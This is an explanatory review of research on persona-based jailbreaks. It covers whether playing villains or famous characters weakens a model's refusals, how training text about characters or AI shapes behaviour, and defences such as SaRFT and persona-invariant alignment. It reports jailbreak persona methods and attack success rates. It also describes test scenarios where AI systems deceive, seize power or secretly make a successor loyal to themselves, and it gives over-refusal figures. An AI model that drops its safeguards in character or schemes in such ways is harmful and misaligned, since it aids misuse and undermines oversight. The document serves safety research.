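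The researchers attribute the decline to safety training, which rewards honesty and helpfulness and so discourages deceit and selfishness. This is plausible and would explain why the sharpest fall comes with the egoists. But the study did not compare models before and after safety training. Villains are also rare in the collection the characters came from. If they are similarly rare in pre-training text, models may have had fewer examples to learn from.

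The model rankings give the safety explanation only limited support. GLM-4.6 played villains best, scoring 2.96, although it ranked only tenth on a public leaderboard of general chatbots. Claude Opus 4.1 came 16th of 18 entries, with 2.48, and Yi and colleagues cite the Claude models as examples of strong safety training making a model worse at playing villains. But DeepSeek V3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max ranked below it. With reasoning switched off, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.75 points lower on villains than on paragons, and xAI's Grok 4 Fast dropped almost as much, by 0.72.

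### A bad performance can still do harm

A model can play a villain unconvincingly and still give more harmful answers than it would as itself. Suppose a model gives harmful help with 5 per cent of requests in its own voice and 30 per cent when it plays a villain who mostly shouts. The role has greatly weakened its safeguards, despite the poor portrayal.

Yi and colleagues measured how well the text fitted a character from a book. In their scenes, characters came into conflict with each other, and no user asked how to commit fraud. Wei and colleagues asked direct questions and measured whether the answers were unsafe, not whether they suited the character. The platforms they tested also often tune their models for role-play, while Yi and colleagues used general models as their developers released them. GPT-4o is the closest to a model shared by both studies, but Wei and colleagues tested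 it only without a character.

Poor acting might even raise the number of unsafe answers. A subtle villain played as openly abusive is less faithful to the story and more likely to trigger a judge that looks for toxic content. Toxic replies to questions about other kinds of harm were more common on the platforms (7.7 per cent) than among the general models (3.2 per cent). That share is still small, so open abuse explains only a little of the platforms' poor record, though it may explain more of the villains' unsafe answers.

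Excessive helpfulness could have the same effect. In the scene with the tyrant, the rater deducted 5 points from Claude's Maeve for revealing the location of a key too readily, because a manipulative queen would have bargained with the secret. This is weak characterisation in a story, but the same readiness to share information would be a safety failure if a user asked her for something dangerous. A more faithful Maeve might lie or demand a favour first. *The Assistant in disguise* described characters who kept the Assistant's habit of offering help, so a character could have a villain's values and still be eager to help.

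A model that plays a character better may also behave worse. In Personascope, the version of Voldemort with the greatest depth also had the most value drift, although depth doesn't measure how well a character is written. To learn how acting and harm are related, researchers would have to score the same answers for both, with the same model playing heroes and villains. They would also have to separate a character's disposition from how well the model already knows the character, as Jun and colleagues set out to do.

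## Does the amount of web text about a character explain its effect?

The amount of text about a character is probably not enough to explain why some characters weaken a model's safeguards more than others. When a prompt describes a character fully, models play invented characters about as well as famous ones. In an experiment that changed the training text, how AI characters behaved in the text mattered much more than how much text there was about them. Neither result comes from a test of jailbreaks, though, and a famous name may still help when the prompt includes little else about the character.

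### The hypothesis and its rivals

A model can speak as Lord Voldemort after reading only his name because its pre-training text included a great deal about him. If more text gives a model a fuller picture of a character, and so makes it play the character more completely, the characters with the most text might also weaken its safeguards most. Keturakis's explanation for the choice of names such as Khajiit relies on a similar assumption.

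The last step of that argument is the weakest. Marie Curie is one of the most famous scientists in history. In the Personascope tests, models adopted her identity deeply, but their behavior hardly changed. A model may need a lot of training text about a character to play her convincingly, but that text doesn't by itself make the model more harmful.

A character's conduct may matter more than the amount of text about them. Accounts of Voldemort are full of murder and torture, unlike accounts of Curie. If conduct matters more, a minor villain might work as well as a famous one, provided the training data contains enough text to show that he is cruel.

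A user can also describe a character, such as a ruthless criminal, in enough detail that the model may not need to have read about him before. Almost no web text described DAN when it first spread. Researchers have also found that persona descriptions with names and backgrounds removed can still reduce refusals, so a famous name is not necessary, though it may help.

Fame could even make a character less effective if safety training covers the best-known characters. A developer writing role-play examples for training is more likely to think of Voldemort than of a villain from a little-known novel.

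These explanations are compatible. A model might need some minimum amount of text to recognise a name, after which the character's conduct matters more than additional text. Researchers could not distinguish these explanations from a simple correlation between fame and harmful answers.

### How to count text about a character

The most direct method is to search the training data, which is possible only when the developer has published it, as the Allen Institute for AI has for its OLMo models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish theirs, so anyone studying ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini has to use other sources to estimate how much text there is about a character.

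Even with the data, a search needs rules about what counts as a mention. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), a study of open-ended writing, identifies references to the world of *Harry Potter* by matching text against lists of character names, places such as Hogwarts and words such as "Horcrux". It also uses a judge model to mark excerpts that assume the fictional world without explaining it, which a list of names would miss.

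Searching for a character's name can miss relevant text and include irrelevant text. Many characters in the *Harry Potter* books refuse to say Voldemort's name and call him "You-Know-Who", so a search for "Voldemort" misses some of the passages that show how much they fear him. The surnames Black, Wood and Moody are also ordinary English words, so a search of the whole web for them would return millions of pages unrelated to the characters.

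A search restricted to the original books would miss most of the text about their characters in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) illustrates this with a hypothetical case in which J.K. Rowling might equally well have named her hero Leo Osborne. "Harry Potter" would still be the more familiar name to a model that was never trained on the novels, because its training data would include Wikipedia articles, news, reviews and fan writing about him.

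Fan fiction can be much larger than the work it builds on. *Harry Potter and the Action Prediction Challenge from Natural Language* (2019) describes an attempt to train a system to predict which spell a character would cast. The researchers found only 432 uses of spells in the novels, so they turned to completed English stories on FanFiction.net and extracted 82,836, about 190 times as many. *The Oscars of AI Theater* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of role-playing research, estimates that the volume of fan fiction about characters like Harry Potter is thousands of times that of the original. The survey gives no count, but its estimate is consistent with the spell figures, which come from one site and leave out unfinished stories and other languages.

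More fan fiction does not necessarily mean more text that portrays the character as published. Chen and colleagues warn that fan authors often write characters who behave quite differently from the originals. Voldemort, for example, might be a murderer in one story and a devoted father in another. Both stories add to the amount of text about him, but they give a model conflicting examples of how he behaves.

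Readers can search Archive of Our Own, a large fan fiction site, by tags for character, relationship and content, as *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) describes, so a researcher could count violent stories about a character separately from romances. The paper also classifies about half of the fiction requests in a collection of chatbot conversations as fan fiction, and calls this an underestimate. But this figure measures what people ask chatbots to write, and a character can be popular with users without having much text in the training data. Chat counts on character platforms have the same limitation.

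Wikipedia and Fandom, a site that hosts fan-written encyclopedias, are easier to search. Their pages give a rough idea of how much people have written about a character, but a page may be long only because one enthusiastic editor recorded minor details. Hundreds of stories may also portray a fact that an encyclopedia states only once.

Another approach is to test what the model has memorized. *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (2023) found that models rarely reproduced long passages from randomly chosen texts, but were more likely to do so with popular works such as *Harry Potter*. This is good evidence that a work's popularity affects how much of it models memorize, but it doesn't show that a model that can reproduce a villain's lines is more likely to help with a crime.

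Whatever the method, researchers should compare counts by ratio. A model probably learns much more about a character between the 10th page and the 1,000th than between the 1,000,000th and the 1,000,990th, although both gaps are 990 pages. Researchers usually take the logarithm of the count, so that every tenfold increase is an equal step.

### Do models play famous characters better?

*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied which features of a character affect how well a model plays it by comparing 109 known characters with 102 invented ones. The known characters were major figures from 34 well-known films, dramas and animated works. Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarised each one's Fandom page into a profile with 28 fields, including appearance, personality, relationships, goals and abilities.

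The researchers made the invented characters in a similar way, so that the two groups would differ mainly in familiarity. They combined randomly chosen attributes and discarded combinations that made no sense, such as an age that didn't fit the character's education. Another model then wrote 34 stories about these characters, and Claude summarised the stories into the same profile format. The profiles averaged 622 words for known characters and 551 for invented ones.

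GPT-4o rated the morality of every profile from 1 to 10. The researchers classed characters rated 5 or lower as immoral, which gave 105 immoral and 106 moral characters. Three graduate students labelled 40 of the profiles independently, and their majority verdict matched GPT-4o's in 90 per cent of cases.

Five open models from 2025 then played the characters in two tests. In PersonaGym, a character answered one question at a time, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5. In CoSER, three characters from the same work played out a scene for 18 turns, and GPT-4o deducted points for flaws in how human they seemed, how faithful they were to their profiles and how well the story developed. A scene counted as immoral if at least two of its three characters were immoral.

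The table gives the differences in average score. A positive number means that known characters scored higher than unknown ones in the familiarity columns, and that moral characters scored higher than immoral ones in the disposition columns.

| Model | Familiarity, PersonaGym | Disposition, PersonaGym | Familiarity, CoSER | Disposition, CoSER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | +0.07 | +0.35 | −2.77 | +6.00 |
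| Qwen3 235B | +0.04 | +0.33 | −1.70 | +8.40 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | +0.05 | +0.32 | −2.00 | +5.89 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.00 | +0.20 | −2.01 | +6.53 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.01 | +0.29 | −4.53 | +9.22 |

Familiarity had little effect on PersonaGym scores. Known characters scored higher than invented ones by a statistically significant margin on two models, but the gap was at most 0.07 points. On CoSER, invented characters scored higher on all five models, but the difference was significant only for DeepSeek. Disposition had a significant effect on every model in both tests, and immoral characters always scored lower. The profile's format, a structured list or continuous prose, made little difference.

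The researchers call the effect of familiarity "negligible", which is fair for PersonaGym but slightly understates the effect for CoSER. DeepSeek's familiarity gap there is 4.53 points, about half the size of its disposition gap, and the other four models show gaps in the same direction. But the characters with more web text scored lower, which does not fit the web-text hypothesis well.

Jun and colleagues also had people rate a fifth of the characters on two of the models. Their ratings again showed small differences in both directions for familiarity and consistently lower scores for immoral characters.

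### What happens when characters swap names or morals?

Known and invented characters might differ in ways that Jun and colleagues hadn't noticed, so they retested two of the models with altered profiles. They paired each known character with the most similar invented one and swapped only their name, age, gender, origin and appearance. Each new profile combined a known character's identity with an invented character's life, or the reverse.

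A famous name gave no visible advantage. On PersonaGym, scores fell by 0.11 to 0.18 points whichever part of the profile was famous. On CoSER, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.02 to a gain of 0.81. The researchers attributed the slight overall decline to conflicts between the new identity and the rest of the profile.

The name swap is a weaker test of fame's effect than it seems, because it left the character's relationships, goals and abilities in place. If a profile describes a boy wizard's friends and enemies, a model may link it to the original character even under a new name. A stronger test would remove every clue to the character's origin.

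In a second experiment, the researchers kept each character's identity and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrite everything else with the opposite morals. Moral characters rewritten as immoral lost 0.62 to 0.82 points on PersonaGym and about 20 to 22 on CoSER. Immoral characters rewritten as moral gained much less, 0.26 to 0.34 points on PersonaGym and about 2 to 3.5 on CoSER.

The losses are probably larger than the gains because the rewriting damaged the profiles. If it did equal damage in both directions, DeepSeek's loss of 19.89 and gain of 1.79 on CoSER would mean that the rewriting lowered scores by about 9 points and the change in morals shifted them by about 11. That 11-point shift is close to the 9.22-point gap between DeepSeek's scores on the original moral and immoral scenes. A character's disposition therefore still affects the score, though by less than the raw losses.

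Yi and colleagues suggested, but could not test, that later training makes models worse at playing villains. Jun and colleagues tested this by comparing versions of OLMo from before and after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. The gap between moral and immoral scenes on CoSER grew from 4.53 to 7.63 points. Scores for faithfulness to the profile fell from 13.44 to 7.01 in immoral scenes and rose slightly in moral ones. After a final stage of training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, the gap was 6.53 points.

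In all five models, faithfulness fell most when the immoral fields of the profile concerned motives, especially goals and morality, and changed little when they concerned personality traits such as extraversion.

### Why this doesn't settle the question for jailbreaks

Jun and colleagues measured the quality of role-play and did not ask the characters for harmful help. Their results therefore don't show that immoral characters, which scored lower, are safer. They also found that familiarity barely affects role-play quality, but it could still have a larger effect on refusals.

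PersonaGym has four measures of how well the model plays a character and one related to safety, toxicity control, which penalises abusive or harmful replies. Some of the gap between moral and immoral characters on PersonaGym may therefore come from the model giving offensive replies as villains, rather than playing them poorly.

The profiles are a bigger problem for the web-text hypothesis because they give the model about 600 words on a character's history, goals and enemies, leaving little to draw from pre-training. The study shows that familiarity adds almost nothing once the prompt has described the character. Many jailbreaks give only a name and a sentence or two, so the model has to fill in the rest from what it learned in pre-training.

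The Personascope results suggest that the amount of web text about a character can explain its effect. A short prompt brought out much of Voldemort's conduct in GPT-4.1 without describing his crimes, so the model must have drawn largely on its training data.

The study also classes characters only as known or not known. All 109 known characters came from famous works, and a character with ten thousand web pages would count the same as one with ten million. The study therefore can't show whether a model would play the two differently, which is what the hypothesis is about.

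Longer conversations seem to reduce whatever advantage fame gives. Jun and colleagues ran CoSER with three of the models for 6, 12, 18 and 24 turns and found that performance on known characters fell relative to invented ones as the scenes went on. They suggest that a model's prior knowledge of a famous character starts to compete with what has happened in the scene. As evidence, they report that Qwen3 8B attended more to its own earlier words when it played known characters. But it also attended more to the profile and to the other characters' lines, so the measurements don't clearly support this explanation.

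### Are original characters harder to play than memorised ones?

In *Quantifying and Optimizing Global Faithfulness in Persona-driven Role-playing*, Peng and Shang (2024) reach the opposite conclusion from Jun and colleagues. They say that original characters are harder for models to play faithfully than characters the models have memorised, and that memory therefore has a significant influence.

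Their method checks each answer against every statement in a character's description. It gives credit to answers for reflecting the statements relevant to the question and for not contradicting the others. The researchers compared three characters they wrote themselves (a shy guitarist, a strict professor and a secretive spy) with six famous figures, including Hermione Granger, Voldemort and Julius Caesar.

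In one version of the test, Gemma 7B, a small Google model from 2024, received the most relevant statements along with each question. By the paper's figures, its answers satisfied 61 to 80 per cent of the statements about the original characters and 80 to 91 per cent of those about the famous ones.

The different lengths of the descriptions weaken this comparison. The original characters had 8, 19 and 30 statements, and the famous ones had between 77 and 599. When a description has hundreds of statements, most are irrelevant to any one question, and an answer gets credit simply for not contradicting them.

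Peng and Shang also report how far each score exceeds that of a model that always gives neutral answers. These figures imply that the neutral model would score about 45 per cent for the original characters and 77 to 87 per cent for the famous ones. Most of the apparent advantage of fame therefore comes from the scoring, so the study is poor evidence that memory makes a character easier to play.

In the same study, human raters gave Gemma about 2 out of 10 when the prompt included only the names of the three original characters, meaning it got nearly everything wrong. When the prompt included relevant statements, Gemma scored between 5.8 and 6.8. These characters weren't in its training data, so it could get information about them only from the prompt.

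### Does a common word make a better persona?

In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) examined whether a persona's effect depends on how common the word for it is. They gave models 162 roles, such as lawyer, mother and software engineer, and asked them 2,410 multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics. They then compared the models' accuracy in each role with how often the word for that role appeared in books from 2018 and 2019.

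The relationship was weak. The largest correlation for any model was −0.23, so frequency accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation between roles, with more common roles doing slightly worse. For another model the correlation was −0.01. When Zheng and colleagues combined the models and allowed for other features of the prompts, common roles did slightly better instead. A relationship this small, whose direction depends on the analysis, is unlikely to be much use for predicting a persona's effect.

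But the study is only loosely relevant to jailbreaks. A model can interpret the word "lawyer" without thousands of extra pages about lawyers, and information about what a lawyer does won't help it much with physics. Text about a fictional villain also shows him making choices, which the model may imitate when a prompt presents a similar choice. The study could not detect this because it measured correct answers to factual questions.

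### What happens when researchers change the training text?

Adding text about a character during pre-training can show whether that text causes a model's behaviour, which correlations can't. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four small models from scratch, varying how much of the training text was about AI systems and how those systems behaved in it. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, or words and word fragments.

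The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, including unfavourable passages about fictional machines such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The other two models were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. In one set of documents, AI systems deceived people or seized power, and in the other they faced the same temptations but behaved well. The documents included news articles, science fiction and film plots.

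The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it situations with two possible actions. In one, the model had to design its successor and could secretly make the successor loyal to itself. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful action. The documents covered the situations in the middle column but not those in the last column.

| Training text | Situations covered by the added documents | Other situations |
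|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The content of the text mattered, not just the amount. The two sets of extra documents were about the same size, but one slightly increased harmful choices and the other almost eliminated them.

The experiment also gives some support to the idea that the amount of text matters. Removing most text about AI reduced harmful choices by 14 to 18 percentage points, so ordinary discussion of AI seems to increase them overall. But adding more text about badly behaved AI made little further difference, and none in situations that the documents didn't cover. The training data may already have contained so many stories about dangerous machines that another 1 per cent had little effect.

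Timing seems to matter too. In another comparison, some models were trained on the documents about well-behaved AI throughout pre-training, while others were trained on about a tenth as many in the last 1 per cent of it. After further training as chatbots, the first group chose the harmful action in 13.2 per cent of cases and the second in 15.2 per cent. About ten times as much text gave an advantage of only two percentage points, although the timing also differed between the groups.

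The effect of bad examples did not last. After the same chatbot training, the model trained on extra text about badly behaved AI made fewer harmful choices than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that was trained on more examples of it. If this also applies to villains, a model trained on a lot of text about Voldemort might be easier to train not to act like him.

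It is unclear whether the experiment's result applies to fictional characters. Its texts described AI systems, and the model was told that it was an AI system, so the texts were about the character it was already playing, whereas a user has to ask for Voldemort. The questions also offered only two choices and contained no jailbreaks. The researchers trained each version only once, because a run is expensive, and the models were far smaller than commercial ones.

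Fiction as a whole may affect role-play differently from text about one character. Chen and colleagues say that, in their experience, pre-training on many novels helps a model meant for role-play, especially if the novels are set in unrealistic worlds, but they give no measurements. Even if they are right, the novels could help by teaching a model how characters talk in general, without making the most famous characters any more effective.

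### How fame can get the credit for villainy

A study comparing famous and obscure characters could find a large effect of fame where none exists. Suppose that a model gives harmful answers to 20 per cent of requests when it plays a villain and 5 per cent when it plays a hero, whether or not the character is famous. A researcher tests 40 famous characters and 40 obscure ones. The famous group has 30 villains and 10 heroes, perhaps because people remember great villains, and the obscure group has 10 villains and 30 heroes. The rate of harmful answers would be about 16 per cent for the famous group and 9 per cent for the obscure group, only because the famous group has more villains.

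| Group | Villains (20% harmful) | Heroes (5% harmful) | Average for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 30 | 10 | 16.25% |
| Obscure | 10 | 30 | 8.75% |

The rate is 16.25 per cent for famous characters and 8.75 per cent for obscure ones, but the whole difference comes from the larger number of villains in the famous group. Among villains alone, and among heroes alone, famous and obscure characters have the same rate. This is an example of confounding, in which the effect of one feature is mixed up with the effect of another.

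Confounding can also hide a real effect. Suppose that fame does add five percentage points, raising the rate from 20 to 25 per cent for villains and from 5 to 10 per cent for heroes, but this time the famous group has 10 villains and 30 heroes and the obscure group has 30 villains and 10 heroes. The famous group then averages 13.75 per cent and the obscure group 16.25 per cent, so the famous group looks safer even though fame makes every character less safe.

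Other differences between characters could mislead a researcher in the same way. Famous characters may have longer profiles, more violent stories or more fan-written jailbreaks, so a researcher has to measure each of these or keep it equal across characters. Jun and colleagues sensibly balanced disposition across their full set of characters, and the profiles they used were similar in length.

### An experiment that could answer the question

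None of these studies compares the amount of text about a character with the harmful answers a model gives when it plays that character. A fairly easy first step would be to take a model with public training data and choose pairs of characters with the same disposition, where the data contains at least a hundred times as much text about one as about the other. The model would receive the same harmful requests for each character under three prompts, all with the same instruction to stay in character: the name alone, the name with a full description, and the description without the name.

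If the model relies on training text about a character, the famous character of each pair should produce more harmful answers when the prompt gives only the name, and the difference should shrink when the prompt adds a description. If developers have trained the model to be careful with famous villains, those villains should produce fewer harmful answers than obscure ones when the prompt names them, but not when it describes them without naming them.

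Any two real characters will differ in more than the amount of text about them. In a stronger experiment, researchers would invent the characters and randomly assign how much text about each one to include in the model's training data. For example, they could create 160 characters and write 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 documents about each, with 40 characters at each level. At every level, half the characters would be cruel and half kind, and half of each group would also appear in safety training examples where the model plays the character but refuses a harmful request.

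Researchers could train one model on documents about all 160 characters instead of training a separate model for each. This would take about 444,000 documents, or roughly 330 million tokens at the average length of Tice and colleagues' documents. That is less than the 500 million tokens of invented text that they added in their shortest version of the training. Researchers would have to repeat the training at least a few times, reassigning the amounts of text among the characters, in case one run gave an unusual result.

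If the amount of web text explains the effect, harmful answers should increase with the number of documents about a character, whether the character is kind or cruel. If the character's behavior matters more, the increase should appear only for cruel characters, and it may level off once the model knows what they are like. If safety training explains the effect, characters that appeared in it should produce fewer harmful answers than equally well-known characters that did not. Repeating the test with full descriptions in the prompt would show whether the amount of training text still matters when the user describes the character.

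The analysis should treat each character as one observation, regardless of the number of requests, because answers given as the same character tend to be alike. The requests should include harmless ones, as in any persona test. Some of the invented characters should have contradictory stories, with the same person a murderer in one and a hero in another, because this is closer to the fan fiction that models learn from.

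## How can a model be trained to keep its safeguards in character?

Further training can preserve most of a model's refusals while it plays a character, at least in small open models. The most direct approach is to train the model to treat a harmful request the same way whichever character it is playing. With unfamiliar personas, this training cut harmful answers from 60 to 5 per cent of requests in one model and from 30 to 5 per cent in another. Nobody has shown that such a defence holds against an attacker who searches for new weaknesses after the training.

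### What role-play training does to safety

Character platforms often tune their models for role-play. *Beware of Your Po!* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how this affects a model's safety. In the paper's opening example, a model uses the playful tone of Po, the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, to justify harmful actions.

The researchers fine-tuned 95 versions of Llama 3 8B, each on one character from RoleBench, a public dataset of answers written in character. Before this training, the model refused 98.5 per cent of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. Afterwards, the 95 versions refused 74.8 per cent on average. The training examples covered general instructions and questions about the character's life, so the loss of safety was a side effect.

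How far refusals fell depended on the character. Zhao and colleagues chose ten characters for closer study, of whom four were mainly good, four mainly bad and two hard to classify. The model trained as Freddy Krueger, the murderer in the *Nightmare on Elm Street* films, refused only 23.5 per cent of harmful requests. The one trained as Gaston, the vain hunter in Disney's *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7 per cent. The Stephen Hawking model refused 88.9 per cent, and the model trained as a fictional ruler called Queen Catherine refused 94 per cent.

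Fine-tuning of any kind might weaken a model's safeguards, but that would not explain a gap of 70 percentage points between Krueger and Queen Catherine. In the study of character platforms, a villain's author might have included a hidden instruction never to refuse. That is a less likely explanation here because the researchers trained every character in the same way.

The refusal rates probably exaggerate the practical danger of the villains, though. GPT-4o judged only whether each answer explicitly rejected the question, so a joke that gave no help counted against the model as much as real instructions did. For example, when a user asked what would happen if they gave their mother bleach, one version of Gaston callously boasted that no one drinks like him, but gave no information that would help a poisoner.

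### How SaRFT limits the damage

Safety-Aware Role-Play Fine-Tuning (SaRFT) selects the training examples most likely to make the model unsafe for each character, and keeps the model close to its original behaviour on those examples.

To do so, the researchers calculate how likely the original model is to produce each training answer under two system prompts. One prompt describes the character, and the other adds instructions to behave badly. They compare each probability with the one the model gives without a system prompt:

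Role score = log (probability with the character prompt ÷ probability with no prompt)

Unsafe score = log (probability with the bad-behaviour prompt ÷ probability with no prompt)

SaRFT counts an example as risky if its unsafe score is higher than its role score. Since both formulas divide by the same number, this happens when the bad-behaviour prompt makes the answer more likely than the character prompt does. For example, if one of Gaston's lines has a probability of 5 in a million with the character prompt and 8 in a million with the bad-behaviour prompt, SaRFT would treat it as risky.

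This test selected about 41 per cent of Gaston's examples and 40 per cent of Krueger's, compared with 27 per cent of Queen Catherine's and 20 per cent of Hawking's. When the researchers read the selections for Gaston, the risky lines tended to be more abrasive and exaggerated than the others. Hawking's risky lines had fewer signs of his character. The test seems to respond to tone as well as dangerous content.

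SaRFT then trains the model to minimise this quantity:

Total loss = imitation loss on all examples + λ × divergence from the original model on risky examples

The imitation loss falls as the model gets better at reproducing the character's answers. The divergence is KL divergence, a standard measure that is zero when two models give every possible answer the same probability and increases as they differ. The number λ sets how much the divergence counts. The model still learns from the risky examples, but training penalises it for moving far from its original behaviour on them. Zhao and colleagues set λ separately for each character and model, which could mean a lot of tuning for a platform with thousands of characters.

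### What SaRFT preserved

The researchers tested SaRFT on Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, all from 2024. The table gives averages over the ten characters when training could change all of a model's parameters. The refusal rates combine three sets of harmful requests.

| Model | Refusals before role-play training | After plain role-play training | After SaRFT | Role-play score, plain training | Role-play score, SaRFT |
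|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% | 26.6 | 26.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% | 26.4 | 26.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.1% | 28.6 | 28.7 |

SaRFT recovered between 56 and 82 per cent of the refusals lost through plain training, with almost no change in the role-play score. That score is a limited measure of role fidelity because it counts how much of an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer, which can't show whether a villain is still menacing. Half of the score also comes from general instructions with no role-play. On the other half, which tests knowledge of the character, SaRFT still matched plain training.

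With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, SaRFT brought refusals to between 93 and 97 per cent. This time it reduced the role-play score, losing roughly 14 to 20 per cent of the improvement from plain training.

About 70 per cent of SaRFT's gain in refusals on Llama came from keeping the model near its original behaviour on some part of the data, and the rest came from choosing that part by character. When the researchers applied the same penalty to a random selection of the same size, the refusal rate rose from 73 to 82.9 per cent. SaRFT's own selection raised it to 87.1 per cent.

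Zhao and colleagues also tried five existing jailbreaks, including one in which the model answers as an amoral Machiavellian chatbot. The original Llama refused every request under that persona. It refused 53 per cent after plain role-play training and 73 per cent after SaRFT. Gemma refused only 6 per cent before role-play training and 7 per cent after SaRFT. The method can preserve a model's existing safeguards, but it doesn't add missing ones.

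The researchers report that resistance improved notably across all five jailbreaks after fine-tuning. It did for Qwen and Gemma, but Llama's average refusal rate fell from 78.8 to 62.5 per cent even with SaRFT. The researchers attribute the improvements partly to the models becoming worse at reading disguised text, which would be more a loss of ability than a gain in judgement.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *The Rise of Darkness* that their method for role-playing agents improved safety scores while maintaining usefulness.

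### Treating a request the same in every role

SaRFT protects a model from the fine-tuning that teaches it a character, whereas most people who attempt a jailbreak supply the character in a prompt. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, designed persona-invariant alignment for that case. Its aim is that a persona should have no effect on whether the model answers a harmful request safely:

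Probability of a safe answer, given the persona and the request ≈ probability of a safe answer, given the request alone

If a model speaking as itself refuses 98 per cent of requests to explain how to forge a prescription, it should refuse about as often when it plays a nurse or a smuggler, though the two characters can still speak differently.

The method is a form of adversarial self-play, in which one program looks for a model's weaknesses and another trains the model to remove them. The attacking program supplies personas under which the model gives harmful answers. Li and colleagues kept 100 short, varied personas that each succeeded with at least 60 per cent of requests. They describe repeating the cycle of attack and training but don't report how many rounds they ran.

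The training set had 35,000 examples. Of these, 10,000 paired a harmful request with one of the 100 personas and gave the model a safe answer to prefer and a harmful answer to avoid. Another 10,000 also gave a safe and a harmful answer but used no persona. The remaining 15,000 were ordinary tasks and harmless requests that sound dangerous. The researchers had another model rewrite a third of the answers to these in random personas, so that the trained model wouldn't learn to treat every persona as a sign of a harmful request.

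The training minimises a sum of three losses:

Total loss = preference loss + 0.1 × imitation loss + consistency loss

The preference loss teaches the model to favour the safe answer in each pair, and the imitation loss helps it keep its ordinary abilities. The consistency loss compares the model's output probabilities on a harmful request with and without the persona. It holds the answer without the persona fixed as the target and adjusts only the answer in character. Otherwise, training might bring the two into agreement by making the model less safe without the persona.

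Using the model's own behavior without a persona as the training target works only where that behavior is already safe. If the model would help with a harmful request without a persona, the consistency loss would teach it to help in character too, so the method also needs the preference pairs.

To support the consistency loss, Li and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much a persona can influence the model's answers. The limit is based on the KL divergence from the in-character answers to a target that doesn't depend on the persona. But KL divergence depends on the order of comparison, and they train with the reverse order because they expect it to preserve a wider range of safe answers. The proof therefore motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that the loss they used has the same effect.

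The loss also covers more than the stated aim, because it compares whole answers and not just their safety. It may therefore train a model playing a villain to refuse in the Assistant's voice instead of the villain's.

### How well persona-invariant alignment worked

The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, both from 2024. Each experiment took about three hours on four consumer graphics cards. They then tested the models with unfamiliar personas based on personality types, which a different search had developed against a third model. The first and third columns of figures below show the average attack success rate over seven sets of requests, and the other two show how often the models refused harmless requests.

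| Training | Qwen: harmful answers | Qwen: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful answers | Llama: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 60.1% | 5.4% | 30.2% | 12.8% |
| Preference training alone | 44.7% | 6.7% | 15.2% | 16.2% |
| Imitation training alone | 12.2% | 19.7% | 7.5% | 15.8% |
| Full method without the consistency loss | 9.9% | 11.4% | 7.2% | 18.5% |
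| Full method | 5.4% | 9.1% | 5.2% | 17.9% |

The consistency loss reduced harmful answers and unnecessary refusals in both models, which supports the idea behind it. But most of the drop in harmful answers came from the preference pairs and ordinary examples. On Llama, adding the consistency loss lowered the rate of harmful answers by only two more points.

The effect on unnecessary refusals also differed between models. Llama refused more harmless requests after training with Li and colleagues' method than after imitation training. Their conclusion that the method consistently avoids the excessive refusals caused by imitation training is fair for Qwen but not for Llama.

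The models also became more resistant to jailbreaks that real users had shared. On the 1,405 jailbreak prompts in Shen and colleagues' collection, tested without any added persona, the rate of harmful answers fell from 32.9 to 14 per cent for Qwen and from 13.3 to 3.2 per cent for Llama. The collection includes prompts with named characters such as Hermione Granger, but Li and colleagues don't report separate results for them.

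The training barely changed the models' scores on CharacterEval, a Chinese test of role-playing. Qwen's score for consistency with its character fell from 2.83 to 2.82 and Llama's from 2.69 to 2.63. These averages could still hide a decline in how well the two models play villains, which models already play less faithfully than heroes. Llama's general ability hardly changed. Qwen's scores for general ability fell by about two points on average, mostly because of a test of school science, where the other kinds of training lowered its score nearly as much.

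The choice of test personas may make the defence look stronger than it is. On StrongREJECT requests, the test personas succeeded 19.5 per cent of the time against the original Llama, compared with 63.9 per cent for personas that a search had developed against Llama itself. An attacker with access to the protected model could run a search against it, but Li and colleagues report no such test.

### Training a safe character into the model

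In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) take a different approach, called safe-role internalisation. They fine-tune a model to become one trustworthy character by default, hoping that the character's values will hold under attack. The idea fits the persona-selection explanation, in which training changes which character a model is most likely to be.

Ordinary safety training, which uses many pairs of harmful requests and refusals, may mainly teach a model to begin its answers to such requests with words like "I cannot". If an attacker can make the answer begin with agreement instead, the model may go on to help.

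To create the safe character, the researchers had Qwen3-Max write a profile of a fictional Chinese person who is honest, kind, polite and competent at almost any task. To reveal this person's values, they used 300 items from a personality questionnaire, 60 from a test of personality types and 249 from the World Values Survey.

They justify this choice with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that an answer came from a particular role:

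P(role | question, answer) = P(answer | question, role) × P(role) ÷ P(answer | question)

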